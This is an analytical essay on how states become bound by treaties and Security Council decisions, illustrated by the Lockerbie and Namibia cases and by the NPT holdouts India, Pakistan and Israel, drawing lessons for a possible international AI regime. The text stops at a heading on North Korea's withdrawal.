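# Binding states that refuse: Security Council decisions, treaty consent and withdrawal, and what they mean for an AI regime

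## How a state becomes bound: treaty consent and the Charter's exception

A state acquires most of its duties under international law by agreeing to them, usually in a treaty, and it may refuse. No international legislature can pass a law for every country. The freedom to refuse does little damage when a treaty mainly serves the states that join it, but a great deal when a regime protects nobody unless almost every state keeps the rules. Nuclear non-proliferation is the best-known example of such a regime, and the international limits that some researchers and officials now propose for advanced artificial intelligence (AI) would be another.

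Suppose most governments accept a ceiling on some dangerous activity and admit inspectors to check it, but one government refuses both. The others have no legal claim against it just because they think the refusal reckless. They need a source for the duty they want the state to perform. One source is a treaty that contains the rule, if the state has joined it. The other is an order from the United Nations (UN) Security Council, the fifteen-member body with the main responsibility for international peace, because every UN member has promised in advance to carry out such orders. Any plan for dealing with a holdout state, meaning one that never joined a regime or has left it and refuses its rules, depends on how far these two sources reach.

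### Treaties and outsiders

The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, in force since January 1980, sets out the rules on making, keeping and leaving treaties. LegaCarta's *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, an entry in the International Trade Centre's guide to treaties, describes it as a codification of custom, meaning rules that were already binding because states followed them as law. This matters because Article 4 limits the Convention to treaties that states conclude after it has come into force for them, and the UN Charter (1945) and the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, or NPT (1968), are both older. The Vienna rules apply to those two treaties only so far as they restate custom, which lawyers accept more readily for the basic articles than for some of the rules on withdrawal.

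Article 26 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties provides that a treaty in force binds its parties, who must perform it in good faith (FCDO, 1980). A party is a state that has consented to be bound by the treaty and for which the treaty is in force. Under Article 34, which lawyers call the third-party rule, a treaty creates neither obligations nor rights for an outside state without that state's consent.

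Articles 35 and 36 set different standards for burdens and benefits. An outside state takes on an obligation only if the parties meant to create one and the state expressly accepts it in writing. For a right, its assent is presumed until it indicates otherwise. Treaty parties can therefore treat an outside state's silence as acceptance of a benefit, such as access to a technology or a seat at meetings, but not of a limit.

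The third-party rule also applies among a treaty's own members. Under Article 40, an amendment does not bind an existing party that declines to join the amending agreement. A regime for a fast-moving technology would need to revise its rules often, and each ordinary amendment would let any party reject the new rule while remaining a party to the old one. Negotiators can avoid this by writing a different amendment procedure into the original treaty, because Article 40 applies only where the treaty does not provide otherwise.

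Two further articles qualify the consent rule. Article 38 leaves open the possibility that a treaty rule will come to bind outsiders as custom, but only if states generally recognise it as such, and a determined holdout has every reason to object while the custom is forming. Article 52 makes a treaty void if one side procured it by a threat or use of force that violates the Charter's principles, but it does not mention economic pressure. Governments may therefore offer or withhold trade to get a holdout's signature without voiding the treaty under Article 52.

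Inspection shows most plainly the limits set by the third-party rule, under which a treaty cannot bind a state without its consent. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that governments do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. Its inspectors get their right to enter a country from a safeguards agreement between the agency and that state. Because the agency was itself created by treaty, a state that has signed no safeguards agreement does not have to admit them. Joining the NPT does not by itself give inspectors access. A party without nuclear weapons promises in that treaty to conclude a safeguards agreement, and it breaks the promise if it delays, but until it signs there are no agreed terms for inspection. An AI inspectorate set up by treaty would likewise have no right to enter a state that had not consented.

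### Leaving, and what survives

Consent can also end. Under Article 42 of the Vienna Convention, a party may withdraw only as the treaty or the Convention allows. Article 54 sets out the two ordinary ways to withdraw, which are to follow the treaty's own terms or to obtain the consent of all the parties. Arms control treaties usually include an exit clause that sets out how a party may withdraw. The NPT's exit clause is Article X, which North Korea relied on.

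Where a treaty has no exit clause, Article 56 presumes that parties may not withdraw. A party may leave only if the parties evidently intended to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies a right to withdraw, and it must give at least twelve months' notice. Negotiators who omit an exit clause therefore make withdrawal harder to justify, but they may also deter states that will join only if they have a clear way to leave.

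A party with no usable way to withdraw might argue that circumstances have changed, but Article 62 makes this hard. Under the text archived by the UN refugee agency, UNHCR, the change must be fundamental and one the parties did not foresee. The old circumstances must have been an essential basis of their consent, and the change must radically transform the duties still to be performed. A state cannot rely on a change caused by its own breach. Rapid technical progress seems a natural basis for this argument, so an AI treaty would be open to it unless the text recorded that the parties expected such progress.

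A party that relies on a ground in the Convention must also notify the others in writing, with reasons, and normally wait at least three months. If another party objects, they must seek a peaceful settlement, and after twelve months without one either side may start a conciliation, whose report is not binding. Article 66 lets parties go to the International Court of Justice only in disputes about treaties that conflict with the most fundamental norms of international law. In other disputes, the procedure slows a departure but provides no judge who can stop it.

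Under Article 70, a state no longer has to perform a treaty once its withdrawal takes effect, but the rights, obligations and legal situations that performance had already created stay in place. A state that breaks a treaty and then leaves it is still responsible for the breach, though it no longer has to admit inspectors. These rules apply unless the treaty provides otherwise, so negotiators could make some duties outlast membership, such as the duty to allow inspection of equipment that a state acquired as a party. Article 43 adds that withdrawal does not affect duties that the state owes under international law independently of the treaty, which include those imposed by a Security Council order.

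A state that stays in a treaty and cheats is still clearly bound by it, so the difficulty is the remedy. Article 60 lets the other parties respond to a material breach by suspending or ending the treaty, in whole or in part. If they all agree, they can do this either with the offender alone or among all the parties. A party specially affected by the breach may suspend the treaty between itself and the offender. If the breach radically changes every party's position, as it might in disarmament, any other party may suspend its own performance. All of these responses release at least one state from the rules. That is a sensible sanction in a trade agreement, but in an arms limitation treaty it threatens the offender with an arms race, which it may have wanted or at least prepared for.

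### What the Security Council can order

The Charter offers another way to bind a state, but if any step fails, the Council can only give advice. First, under Article 39, the Council determines that there is a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. It may then either make recommendations or decide on measures. The Charter does not define a threat to the peace, so the governments voting on the Council decide whether one exists. The threat need not involve an armed attack or even the prospect of one state attacking another, as the Libyan case below shows.

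Once the Council has made that finding, it can act under the rest of Chapter VII, the part of the Charter on threats to the peace. Article 41 covers measures short of force, such as interrupting trade, transport and communications and breaking diplomatic relations. Article 42 allows force if the Council considers those measures inadequate. The drafters expected members to supply troops under special agreements that each state would ratify for itself (Article 43), so even for the use of force, the Charter's plan for raising troops depended on national consent.

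A decision of this kind needs nine votes out of fifteen, and no negative vote from any of the five permanent members: China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. Until an amendment came into force in August 1965, the Council had eleven members and needed seven votes. Seven of today's ten elected members, acting together, can also block a decision by withholding their votes, since that leaves at most eight in favour. A permanent member can block one alone by voting against it.

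Article 27 requires a party to a dispute to abstain from Council decisions under Chapter VI, on the peaceful settlement of disputes, but it imposes no such duty under Chapter VII. A permanent member may therefore veto Chapter VII measures against itself, which is a serious problem for any plan to have the Council enforce AI rules.

If the vote succeeds, three Charter articles give the decision its force. Under Article 25, UN members agree to accept and carry out the Council's decisions. Under Article 48, all members must take the required action, or only some of them if the Council so determines, and they must act both directly and through the international agencies to which they belong. The Council can therefore work through an existing treaty body instead of creating one. Under Article 103, if a member's Charter duties conflict with its duties under any other international agreement, the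 Charter duties prevail. The Vienna Convention's rules on successive treaties are subject to Article 103.

### Telling an order from advice

Security Council resolutions mix orders with appeals, often in neighbouring paragraphs. Only the orders are decisions in the sense of Article 25. Diplomats bargain over the verbs, and a common rule of thumb is that "decides" creates a duty and "calls upon" does not. The main judicial authority supports the rule more firmly for "decides" than for "calls upon".

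It arose from South Africa's rule over Namibia, then called South West Africa, which it had governed under a League of Nations mandate. The UN General Assembly declared the mandate at an end but had no power to make South Africa leave, so it turned to the Council. In resolution 276 of 1970 the Council declared South Africa's continued presence illegal and called upon all states to refrain from dealings with South Africa that were inconsistent with that declaration. The Council then asked what the legal consequences were for other states, and the International Court of Justice (1971), the UN's principal court, answered in an advisory opinion.

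One objection before the Court was that Article 25 covers only enforcement measures under Chapter VII, which would have made resolution 276 non-binding. The Court rejected this because Article 25 refers to the Council's decisions without qualification and appears outside Chapter VII, next to Article 24 on the Council's general functions. It added that Articles 48 and 49 already oblige members to carry out enforcement measures, so a narrow Article 25 would be redundant. This second argument is weaker, since drafters sometimes repeat themselves. Together, the arguments make a good case that the Council can bind members without invoking Chapter VII.

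A second objection was that the resolutions exhorted states but did not command them. The Court held that a reader must determine case by case whether the Council used its power under Article 25, looking at the resolution's terms, the discussions that led to it, the Charter provisions it invoked and any other circumstances that help. On this test, the Court found that the paragraph beginning "calls upon" was binding, along with the declaration of illegality, largely because the Council had recalled members' duties under Article 25 in an earlier resolution of the same series. Article 41 of the Charter gives the Court some support. Under that article, the Council decides on measures and then may "call upon" members to apply them, so the phrase can introduce an obligation as well as a request.

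The opinion reduces legal certainty. A state that dislikes a resolution can always argue that it is not binding in the circumstances, and an advisory opinion does not bind states as a judgment binds the parties to a case. There is also a reason to prefer Chapter VII even if Article 25 does not require it. Article 2(7) of the Charter bars the UN from intervening in matters essentially within a state's domestic jurisdiction, except through enforcement measures under Chapter VII. A government may therefore object that an order under another chapter interferes in its domestic affairs, but that objection fails against a Chapter VII enforcement measure.

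The Court held that a decision under Article 25 binds Council members that voted against it and UN members that have no seat on the Council. South Africa had also objected that two permanent members abstained on the resolution requesting the opinion, so the permanent members had not concurred as Article 27 requires. The Court relied on decades of practice to find that a voluntary abstention does not count as a veto, and that a permanent member must vote no to block a resolution. This reading lets a permanent member allow a measure it is unwilling to support, which widens what the Council can do in practice.

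### Lockerbie: an order against a treaty right

Unlike the Namibia case, the dispute over the Lockerbie bombing involved a rival treaty of the kind that would test Article 103. On 21 December 1988 a bomb destroyed Pan Am flight 103 over Lockerbie in Scotland. In November 1991 Scotland's chief prosecutor charged two Libyans, and Britain and the United States demanded that Libya surrender them for trial.

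Libya had a serious treaty argument. The 1971 Montreal Convention on crimes against civil aviation obliges a state that finds a suspect on its territory either to extradite him or to submit the case to its own prosecutors. Libya said that its law forbade extraditing its nationals, that it had opened its own inquiry, and that Britain had refused to help with it. On that reading, Britain was violating the treaty and Libya was not.

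The Council first tried persuasion, urging Libya in resolution 731 of 21 January 1992 to respond fully to the requests. On 3 March Libya went to the Court and asked for provisional measures, interim orders to protect a party's rights while a case is pending, to stop Britain from coercing it. On 31 March, three days after the hearings closed, the Council adopted resolution 748. It determined that Libya's failure to renounce terrorism by concrete actions, and in particular its failure to respond to resolution 731, was a threat to international peace. Acting under Chapter VII, it decided that Libya "must now comply" with the paragraph of resolution 731 that had urged it to respond, and that all states should apply sanctions from 15 April.

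In *Questions of Interpretation and Application of the 1971 Montreal Convention* (1992), the International Court of Justice refused Libya's request for an interim order against Britain by eleven votes to five, the day before Security Council sanctions on Libya were due to take effect. The court reasoned that Libya and Britain, as UN members, must carry out Council decisions under Article 25 of the Charter, and that this duty extended at first sight to resolution 748, which imposed the sanctions. Under Article 103, that duty prevailed over their duties under any other agreement, including the Montreal Convention. The rights Libya claimed under that treaty were therefore no longer suitable for protection by interim order. The court reached the same result, by the same vote, in Libya's parallel case against the United States.

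Article 103 gives obligations under the Charter priority over other treaty obligations, but Libya was claiming rights. The article still applies, because Libya's right to prosecute at home and to receive help with its inquiry corresponded to obligations that Britain owed it. Once a Charter duty displaces those obligations, Libya can no longer claim the right. In any case, the Council went further than the wording of Article 103. Resolution 748 called for compliance notwithstanding any rights or obligations under international agreements, and notwithstanding contracts and licences granted before 15 April.

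The order shows that a Council decision can defeat a treaty defence at once, even one already before a court. But the ruling was provisional, and the judges said that they were making no definitive findings of law and left both sides free to argue the issues later. Libya maintained that the Council had declared a threat to the peace simply as a pretext for avoiding the Montreal Convention. The Court never ruled on that claim, because the parties ended the cases by agreement in 2003, before a judgment on the merits. Whether any judge may set aside a Council finding under Article 39 therefore remains unsettled, and a state under Council orders cannot count on a judge doing so.

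### Consent given once

In cases like these, the Council binds states against their will, but its authority to do so comes from a treaty. In Article 25 of the Charter, members "agree" to carry out the Council's decisions. Article 4 opens membership to states that accept the Charter's obligations, and Article 110 required the original signatories to ratify the Charter. The Charter differs from other treaties in what states consent to. A party to the NPT accepts rules it can read before it signs, whereas a UN member accepts a procedure and whatever decisions that procedure later produces.

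Charter amendments can also bind states that reject them. Under Article 108, an amendment comes into force for all members once two thirds of them, including all five permanent members, have ratified it. Under the Vienna Convention's default rule, by contrast, an amendment does not bind a party that declines to join it.

Such broad consent would bind states less firmly if they could withdraw it as soon as the Council acted, and the Charter has no exit clause. The Philippine news site Rappler gives the usual explanation, that the founders deliberately left one out to discourage states from leaving to avoid their obligations. But the delegates at the 1945 San Francisco conference also approved a commentary accepting that a member might feel compelled to withdraw in exceptional circumstances, and that the organisation would not force it to go on cooperating. The test in Article 56 of the Vienna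 Convention is whether the parties intended to allow withdrawal. The lack of an exit clause suggests that they did not, while the commentary is evidence that they did.

In a letter dated 20 January 1965, Indonesia told the UN that it was leaving "at this stage", according to *Indonesia*, the UN's note on the country's membership. In *Withdrawal from the Membership of the United Nations*, Shukla (1966) interpreted the departure as a protest against Malaysia's seat on the Security Council and thought it raised a serious legal problem about whether a member may leave at all. UN officials did not rush to settle the problem. Two days after the date of the letter, Indonesia's flag still flew with the others and its nameplate was still in the Assembly hall, according to Rappler.

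By July 1966 Indonesia had formed a new cabinet and was preparing to return to the United Nations. The New Zealand newspaper the Press, in *Indonesia to Rejoin U.N* (1966), expected the return to be "a matter of mere formality", perhaps an exchange of letters. The return was a formality, as the paper expected. Indonesia announced by telegram on 19 September that it would resume full cooperation, and on 28 September the General Assembly took note and its president invited the Indonesian delegates to take their seats.

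That procedure matters legally because a state that had left the UN would have needed readmission under Article 4, with a recommendation from the Council and a decision of the Assembly. The UN required neither. The title of the UN Office of Legal Affairs' internal memorandum to the Secretary-General, *Resumed Participation of Indonesia in the Activities of the United Nations*, reflects the official view that Indonesia had stopped taking part for about twenty months but had remained a member. On that view, Article 25 would have applied to it throughout.

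The Indonesian episode is a weak precedent. All sides wanted the return to go smoothly, and a formula that avoided the word "withdrawal" suited them. The Council was not trying to enforce anything against Indonesia in those months, so no government or court had to decide whether an order would have bound it. The episode therefore does not settle whether Council decisions would bind a state that left the UN to escape sanctions and stayed away.

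### States outside the UN, and the four cases

A state that never joined the UN has not consented to the Charter, and the third-party rule applies to the Charter as it does to any treaty. Article 2(6) is meant to narrow this gap. It requires the UN to ensure that non-members act in accordance with the Charter's principles, so far as peace and security require it. The duty falls on the UN and, through it, on its members.

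In the Namibia opinion the Court accepted this limit, holding that Articles 24 and 25 do not bind non-member states. But it also held that the illegality of South Africa's presence in Namibia could be asserted against all states, so a non-member that dealt with South Africa over Namibia could not expect the UN or its members to recognise the result. In the Libyan case the Council worded its resolutions to reflect the limit. It "decides" what Libya and all states shall do, but "calls upon" non-members where resolution 748 expressly addresses them.

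In practice, the Security Council puts pressure on a non-member through the UN's members. It can order them to stop trading with the state, ground its aircraft or send its diplomats home, and those orders bind the members whether or not the target has any obligation to the Council. The UN now has 193 members and few states remain outside it, but this is fairly recent. The two Koreas joined only in 1991 and Switzerland in 2002.

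The legal position of a state that refuses a regime therefore depends on which of four situations it is in.

| Situation | What the treaty gives the other parties | What a Security Council decision can add |
|---|---|---|
| UN member that never joined the treaty | No claim, unless the rule has become custom | A duty to comply, by force of Article 25 |
| UN member that withdrew | Claims for earlier breaches, and any duties that the treaty makes survive | A new duty to do what the treaty used to require, or more |
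| Party in breach | A full claim to performance, and the right to suspend the treaty | A second duty that continues even if the state then withdraws |
| State outside the UN | Whatever it accepted, if it joined the treaty | No direct duty; binding orders to members on how to treat it |

A single state can pass through several of these in a few years. One that cheats may come under suspicion, withdraw before the other parties agree on a response, and from then on face only the claims that survive under Article 70. The timing of a Council decision therefore matters. If the Council acts while the state is still a party, its order binds the state alongside the treaty and continues to bind it after withdrawal. If the Council acts after the state withdraws, it must first make an Article 39 finding about a state that may no longer be breaking any treaty.

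It is harder for the Council to make that finding about a general danger than about a named government. But the Charter does not expressly require the threat to come from a particular state, and the Council relied on this in resolution 1540 of 2004 to set rules for every member.

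## States that never joined the NPT, 1968–2008

India, Pakistan and Israel are UN members that have never joined the NPT. All three have built nuclear weapons, and only a Security Council decision could have prohibited this without their consent. The Council addressed Israel in 1981 and the other two in 1998, but it did not order any of them to join the treaty or disarm. The governments that sell reactors and uranium had more influence, at least over India, and they gave up much of that influence in 2008.

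### The bargain and the three refusals

The NPT opened for signature in July 1968 and came into force in March 1970. It has two classes of party, whose obligations Mutalov (2025) summarises in *UN Security Council's Waning Role in Addressing Nuclear Nonproliferation*. Parties without nuclear weapons undertake not to acquire them and accept IAEA safeguards on all their peaceful nuclear activities. The nuclear-weapon states undertake to share civilian technology, to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament and not to hand weapons to anyone.

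Article IX of the NPT defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had made and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, which covers the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. India first tested in 1974, so it could join only as a non-nuclear-weapon state, promising to have no nuclear weapons. Changing the date would require an amendment, which any of the five could block.

The treaty now has 191 parties, counting North Korea, whose withdrawal many governments have never accepted. The only UN members that have never joined are India, Pakistan, Israel and South Sudan, which became independent in 2011. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), in the 2026 yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), estimates that there were 12,187 nuclear warheads worldwide in January. The Indian news site The Wire reports SIPRI's estimates as 190 for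 India and 170 for Pakistan (*India Deploys 12 Nuclear Warheads Mounted on Missiles During Peacetime*, 2026). Israel neither confirms nor denies having nuclear weapons, but SIPRI estimated a year earlier that it had about 90 warheads.

India's government set out its reasons for staying out of the NPT in May 1998, two weeks after its second round of tests, in a statement and a policy paper that the lower house of parliament printed as the Lok Sabha's *Statement by Prime Minister* (1998). In 1965 India and a few other non-aligned countries had proposed a treaty under which the nuclear powers would give up their arsenals if everyone else agreed not to acquire any. The 1968 treaty did not include that exchange, and the major nuclear powers declined to give India the security guarantees it wanted. The government was defending its own tests in the paper, so it had an interest in showing a consistent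 policy. But the paper also quotes Prime Minister Indira Gandhi's warning to parliament in April 1968 that refusing to sign might bring "the stoppage of aid and stoppage of help", which suggests India stayed out knowing it might lose aid.

China was a large part of India's security argument. Atal Bihari Vajpayee, prime minister in 1998, had told parliament in 1994 that China held a large stockpile and that nobody was pressing it to disarm, as Oak (2026) recounts. A security guarantee might have answered that worry, but it could not have answered the complaint that the treaty divides the world into nuclear haves and have-nots, because the treaty's definitions create that division.

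Pakistan also calls the treaty discriminatory, but its main reason for not joining is India. Its delegate told a UN disarmament committee in October 2025 that the NPT was "inherently unequal and discriminatory", according to an automatic transcript, UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2025). He added that Pakistan had demonstrated its weapons only after its neighbour brought nuclear weapons into South Asia, and that its weapons exist to deter aggression.

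Israel's delegate at the same meeting said that the NPT does not solve the Middle East's particular security problems, because some states in the region had joined it and then run secret weapons programmes. His objection was about whether members can be trusted to comply, not about unequal treatment, so having more countries sign would not meet it.

Pakistan and Israel both used the meeting to guard against being bound in another way, through customary law. Each declared that the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons, which neither has joined, creates no such law. Both are building the record of objection they would need if such a custom ever formed.

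India went further and objected to the invitation itself. In *India's Explanation of Vote* (2025), the Permanent Mission of India to the UN argued that urging India to join the NPT promptly and without conditions negates the principle of free consent in the law of treaties. India is not a party to the Vienna Convention but relies on it as custom. The argument is weak because a state that is urged to sign can still refuse, as India has for more than fifty years. India's delegate also repeated, nearly word for word, Vajpayee's 1998 statement to parliament that India does not seek nuclear-weapon status from others and that others cannot grant it.

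### What inspectors may see

The IAEA inspects in all three countries, but under a different kind of safeguards agreement from the one that NPT parties without nuclear weapons sign. Those parties follow a model known as INFCIRC/153. They must declare all the nuclear material in their peaceful activities, and the agency has both the right and the duty to see that safeguards cover all of it. Such a state would break its agreement simply by hiding an enrichment plant.

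India, Pakistan and Israel have agreements of an older type, based on INFCIRC/66, a circular first issued in 1965. These usually begin with a sale in which the supplier will deliver a reactor or its fuel only if the IAEA can inspect it. The buyer and the agency list the delivered items, and inspectors check what is on the list. Safeguards also apply to plutonium produced in a listed reactor, and to any plant that handles that plutonium, for as long as it does. The state promises not to use any of this for military purposes, but makes no promise about facilities that are not on the list.

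In Israel, IAEA inspectors visit a small American-supplied research reactor at Soreq but not the reactor at Dimona, where most analysts believe Israel made the plutonium for its weapons. In Pakistan, they visit the Chinese-built power reactors but not the Khushab reactors, which produce plutonium for the military.

For 2024 the IAEA concluded that the items under safeguards in these three states had remained in peaceful use, but it could draw no conclusions about the rest of their nuclear activity. It could draw no conclusions at all about three NPT parties that had still not brought their safeguards agreements into force.

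In the plan it published in 2006 to separate its civilian and military facilities, India itself decided which reactors to list as civilian. It then had 22 power reactors in operation or under construction, not counting its experimental fast breeders, a type that can produce more plutonium than it consumes. It offered to put 14 of the 22 under safeguards by 2014 and kept eight outside. Six of the 14 were foreign-supplied units that were already under inspection or were going to be, so the offer added eight. Under the plan, inspectors at the Tarapur site may enter units 1 and 2, which the United States supplied, but not units 3 and 4, which India designed and built.

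An agreement with the IAEA, in force from 2009, put the plan into legal form. India also kept the breeders off the list, along with the plants and research reactors that serve its weapons programme. None of this breaches any agreement, but an NPT party without nuclear weapons would violate the treaty by keeping any one of those facilities off its list.

### What the Council asked for in 1981 and 1998

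On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft bombed a research reactor that Iraq was building near Baghdad. Twelve days later, in *Resolution 487 (1981)*, the UN Security Council condemned the attack as a clear violation of the Charter and called on Israel to place its nuclear facilities urgently under IAEA safeguards. The United States joined the unanimous vote. The Council noted that Israel had not joined the NPT, but did not ask it to join.

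The Council also recorded that Iraq had accepted safeguards on all its nuclear activities and that the IAEA had found them satisfactory. Ten years later, after the Gulf War, inspectors uncovered a large secret weapons programme in Iraq. The discovery supports Israel's argument that a neighbour's treaty membership is poor evidence of what the neighbour is doing. It does not show that the 1981 assurance was false when the Council gave it, because much of the programme developed after the bombing.

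India tested nuclear devices on 11 and 13 May 1998, and Pakistan on 28 and 30 May. The UN Security Council responded on 6 June with *Security Council resolution 1172 (1998) on international peace and security*, which was again unanimous and contained a much longer list of requests. The table lists the verbs the Council used in the two resolutions.

| Subject | Resolution 487, to Israel | Resolution 1172, to India and Pakistan |
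|---|---|---|
| Joining the NPT | No request | "Urges" both to join without delay and without conditions |
| IAEA inspection | "Calls upon" Israel to accept it urgently | No separate request |
| Weapons programmes | No request | "Calls upon" both to stop them immediately |
| Nuclear tests | No request | "Demands" that both refrain from further tests |
| Supplies from other states | No request | "Encourages" all states to prevent exports that could help the weapons programmes |
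| Chapter VII | Not invoked | Not invoked |

The Council did not order any state to join the treaty or give up weapons in either resolution. The only operative use of "decides" is in the final paragraph of resolution 1172, where the Council decides to keep the matter on its agenda. Because India and Pakistan could enter the NPT only as states without nuclear weapons, urging them to join was in effect urging them to disarm. The Council made this clear when it recalled that neither could have the status of a nuclear-weapon state.

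The Council also avoided finding a threat to the peace, which would have opened the way to Chapter VII. In 1981 it called the Israeli attack a serious threat to the IAEA's safeguards regime, and in 1998 it called the tests a serious threat to global efforts against proliferation. It came closest in 1998, when the resolution's preamble repeated a 1992 statement by the Council's president that the spread of weapons of mass destruction is a threat to international peace and security.

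The demand about testing is the only part of resolution 1172 with a fair claim to be binding. According to Mutalov, readers usually take both "demands" and "decides" to create a legal duty, but the United States and some others accept only "decides" or an equivalent. The wider test in the Namibia opinion weighs against a duty here, because the Council cited only its general responsibility for peace, and the Russian delegate welcomed the absence of economic sanctions, according to the United Nations' *Resolution 1172 (1998) Unanimously Adopted* (1998). The demand looks more like strong advice than an order, though a lawyer could argue the other side.

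The answer made little practical difference. India had announced a moratorium on testing before the vote, and Pakistan announced one five days after it. Neither has declared a test since. The Council had used its strongest verb on testing, where the two governments were readiest to agree, and weaker verbs on everything they meant to keep.

The Indian Ministry of External Affairs immediately called the resolution "coercive and unhelpful" in *Official Spokesman's response to adoption of UN Security Council Resolution* (1998). Two days later, in *Statement by Prime Minister*, Vajpayee (1998) told parliament that the appeal to stop testing was redundant and the call to stop the weapons and missile programmes was "unacceptable". He argued that such choices belong to every sovereign country and denied that the tests had harmed security anywhere. He did not discuss whether the resolution was binding,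 and he had little reason to because it imposed no sanctions. India then sent his statement to the president of the Council as its formal response.

Pakistan's delegate objected on legal grounds, telling the Council that non-proliferation was strictly outside its competence and that the Council was enforcing it for the first time. The second claim was wrong, since in 1991 the Council had ordered Iraq, under Chapter VII, to give up its weapons of mass destruction. Pakistan could have answered that the Iraqi order followed an invasion and a war. But the Charter lets the Council decide what counts as a threat to the peace, so the objection could not have stopped the members from issuing orders if they had wanted to.

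He made a better point about consistency, saying that the resolution ignored other states outside the treaty that had nuclear weapons. The United Arab Emirates' delegate more bluntly accused the Council of making an exception for Israel and asked it to make the non-proliferation regime binding on all states. No Council member took up that request in 1998.

Israel did not comply with resolution 487. Five years later, the UN General Assembly's *Resolution 41/12* recorded Israel's "refusal to comply" and repeated the call for safeguards. At the IAEA's General Conference, where all the agency's members vote, a resolution on Israel's nuclear programme failed in 1986. A revised version in 1987 demanded that Israel put all its nuclear facilities under safeguards, according to a timeline by UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute. Neither body could turn the Security Council's "calls upon"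 into an order, and the Council, which could, has not done so in forty-five years.

### The suppliers' conditions

India depended more on imports than on the Council's approval. It has little high-grade uranium, and in the 1960s it needed foreign designs for its first power reactors. Conditions on a sale bind the seller, which has consented to them, so they can deprive a buyer of goods even if the buyer has accepted no treaty. This method works where a few states make something that others cannot easily make, which is also the reasoning behind export controls on advanced AI chips.

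Article III.2 of the NPT is an early form of this lever. It bars parties from supplying nuclear material, or equipment specially designed for processing or producing it, to any state without nuclear weapons unless the material is under safeguards. Suppliers took this to require safeguards only on material connected with the sale. A state outside the treaty could therefore buy a reactor, let the IAEA inspect it, and make plutonium for weapons in another reactor it had built itself.

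India's 1974 test exposed an even wider gap. The plutonium came from CIRUS, a research reactor that Canada had supplied and that used American heavy water. India had promised to use both peacefully, but the IAEA had no right to inspect. India described the explosion as peaceful, but Canada disagreed and ended its nuclear cooperation. In 1998, Prime Minister Vajpayee still maintained that India had violated no agreement. The main exporters began meeting in London in 1975 and became the Nuclear Suppliers Group.

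The members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group agree guidelines by consensus, and each government applies them through its own export licences. The guidelines are not a treaty, so no member has a legal claim against another that ignores them. From 1978 they required safeguards on exported items. In April 1992, soon after the discovery of Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme, the members adopted a much stricter rule known as full-scope safeguards. They would sell reactors, fuel and specialised equipment to a state other than the five the NPT recognises as nuclear-weapon states only if it accepted IAEA safeguards on all its nuclear material in peaceful activities, present and future. To buy these items, India, Pakistan and Israel would have to give inspectors the same access as an NPT party, even if they never signed the treaty. In 1995 the NPT's parties endorsed the same condition at the conference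 that extended the treaty indefinitely.

The rule had two exceptions, for contracts signed before it and for supplies needed to prevent a radiation hazard. Russia used the first for two reactors at Kudankulam in southern India, citing a 1988 agreement. It used the second in 2001 to send fuel to Tarapur, over the objections of most other members. Even so, the rule limited India's fuel supply, and in 2007 and 2008 a uranium shortage forced India to run many of its power reactors well below capacity.

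The rule that suppliers adopted in 1992 did not change India's policy on weapons. India tested in 1998, and its leaders had accepted the risk of losing foreign help thirty years before the tests. Other states that had stayed out of the NPT joined in the 1990s, including South Africa in 1991, Argentina in 1995 and Brazil in 1998. Supply conditions may have helped, but these governments were already losing interest in the bomb. South Africa was ending apartheid, and Argentina and Brazil had begun inspecting each other's plants after elected governments replaced their military rulers.

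### The exemption of 2008

In July 2005 US President George W. Bush and Indian Prime Minister Manmohan Singh agreed to open civilian nuclear trade. The United States wanted India as a strategic partner and saw a large market for reactors. Congress changed American law in 2006, and the IAEA's board approved India's new safeguards agreement in August 2008. On 6 September 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group, then 45 governments, exempted India from its full-scope safeguards rule.

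In return, India agreed to separate its civilian and military facilities, accept safeguards on the civilian ones, continue its moratorium on nuclear tests, follow the group's standards for nuclear exports and refrain from spreading enrichment and reprocessing technology. It did not have to join the NPT, stop making plutonium for weapons or let inspectors into the eight reactors it had held back from safeguards. The group's members agreed to consult if any of them thought circumstances required it, but they did not provide for trade to end automatically if India tested again.

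Supporters, among them Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the IAEA, argued that the full-scope rule had gained nothing from India in sixteen years and that the exemption put more of its reactors under inspection. That is true but incomplete. Critics answered that inspecting a power reactor matters little when the state has others for weapons, and that importing uranium for the listed reactors would free India's scarce domestic uranium for the rest. The critics had the stronger argument here, because uranium is interchangeable and safeguards on imported uranium do not limit how India uses what it mines.

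The Nuclear Suppliers Group acts by consensus, so any of its 45 governments could have blocked the waiver of its full-scope safeguards condition for India. Austria, Ireland and New Zealand held out during the final days in Vienna, but gave way after India publicly restated its moratorium and the United States pressed them at the highest level. None of them had much to sell to India, and each had a good deal to lose by blocking Washington. The condition had held while the United States, the largest supplier, backed it, and the group waived it three years after Washington sought an exception.

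India's size explains much of the offer, but not all of it. A smaller state with the same weapons and the same good export record would probably not have received one. Pakistan, whose record was far worse after its scientist A. Q. Khan sold enrichment technology to Libya, Iran and North Korea, asked for equal treatment and did not get it. In October 2025 its ambassador told a UN committee that "discriminatory waivers" were undermining the regime, according to the state news agency APP (*Non-proliferation regime undermined by discriminatory waivers amid growing nuclear dangers*). China, which had joined the group in 2004, still built Pakistan two more reactors at Chashma, arguing that an earlier agreement covered them, and then two at Karachi, and members that had just made an exception for India were poorly placed to object.

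The suppliers kept some of their conditions. In 2011 they decided that only NPT parties may receive enrichment and reprocessing technology, which shuts India out of the most sensitive trade. When India applied to join the group in 2016, China and several others insisted that members belong to the NPT, and the application failed. The suppliers gave up little by these refusals, since few of them wanted to sell enrichment plants to anyone. Restrictions on fuel and reactors might have changed India's position, because India needed both, but exporters wanted to sell them and the suppliers had already lifted those restrictions.

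## The NPT's exit clause and North Korea's withdrawal, 1968–2003

India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the NPT, so they did not violate it by building nuclear weapons. North Korea joined in 1985, and in March 1993 it became the first party to announce its withdrawal. It suspended that notice three months later, then announced its withdrawal again in January 2003. If the second withdrawal took effect, North Korea's nuclear tests since 2006 do not violate the treaty. Most governments have avoided saying whether it did, partly because the wording of the exit clause makes the question hard to answer.

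### What the clause requires

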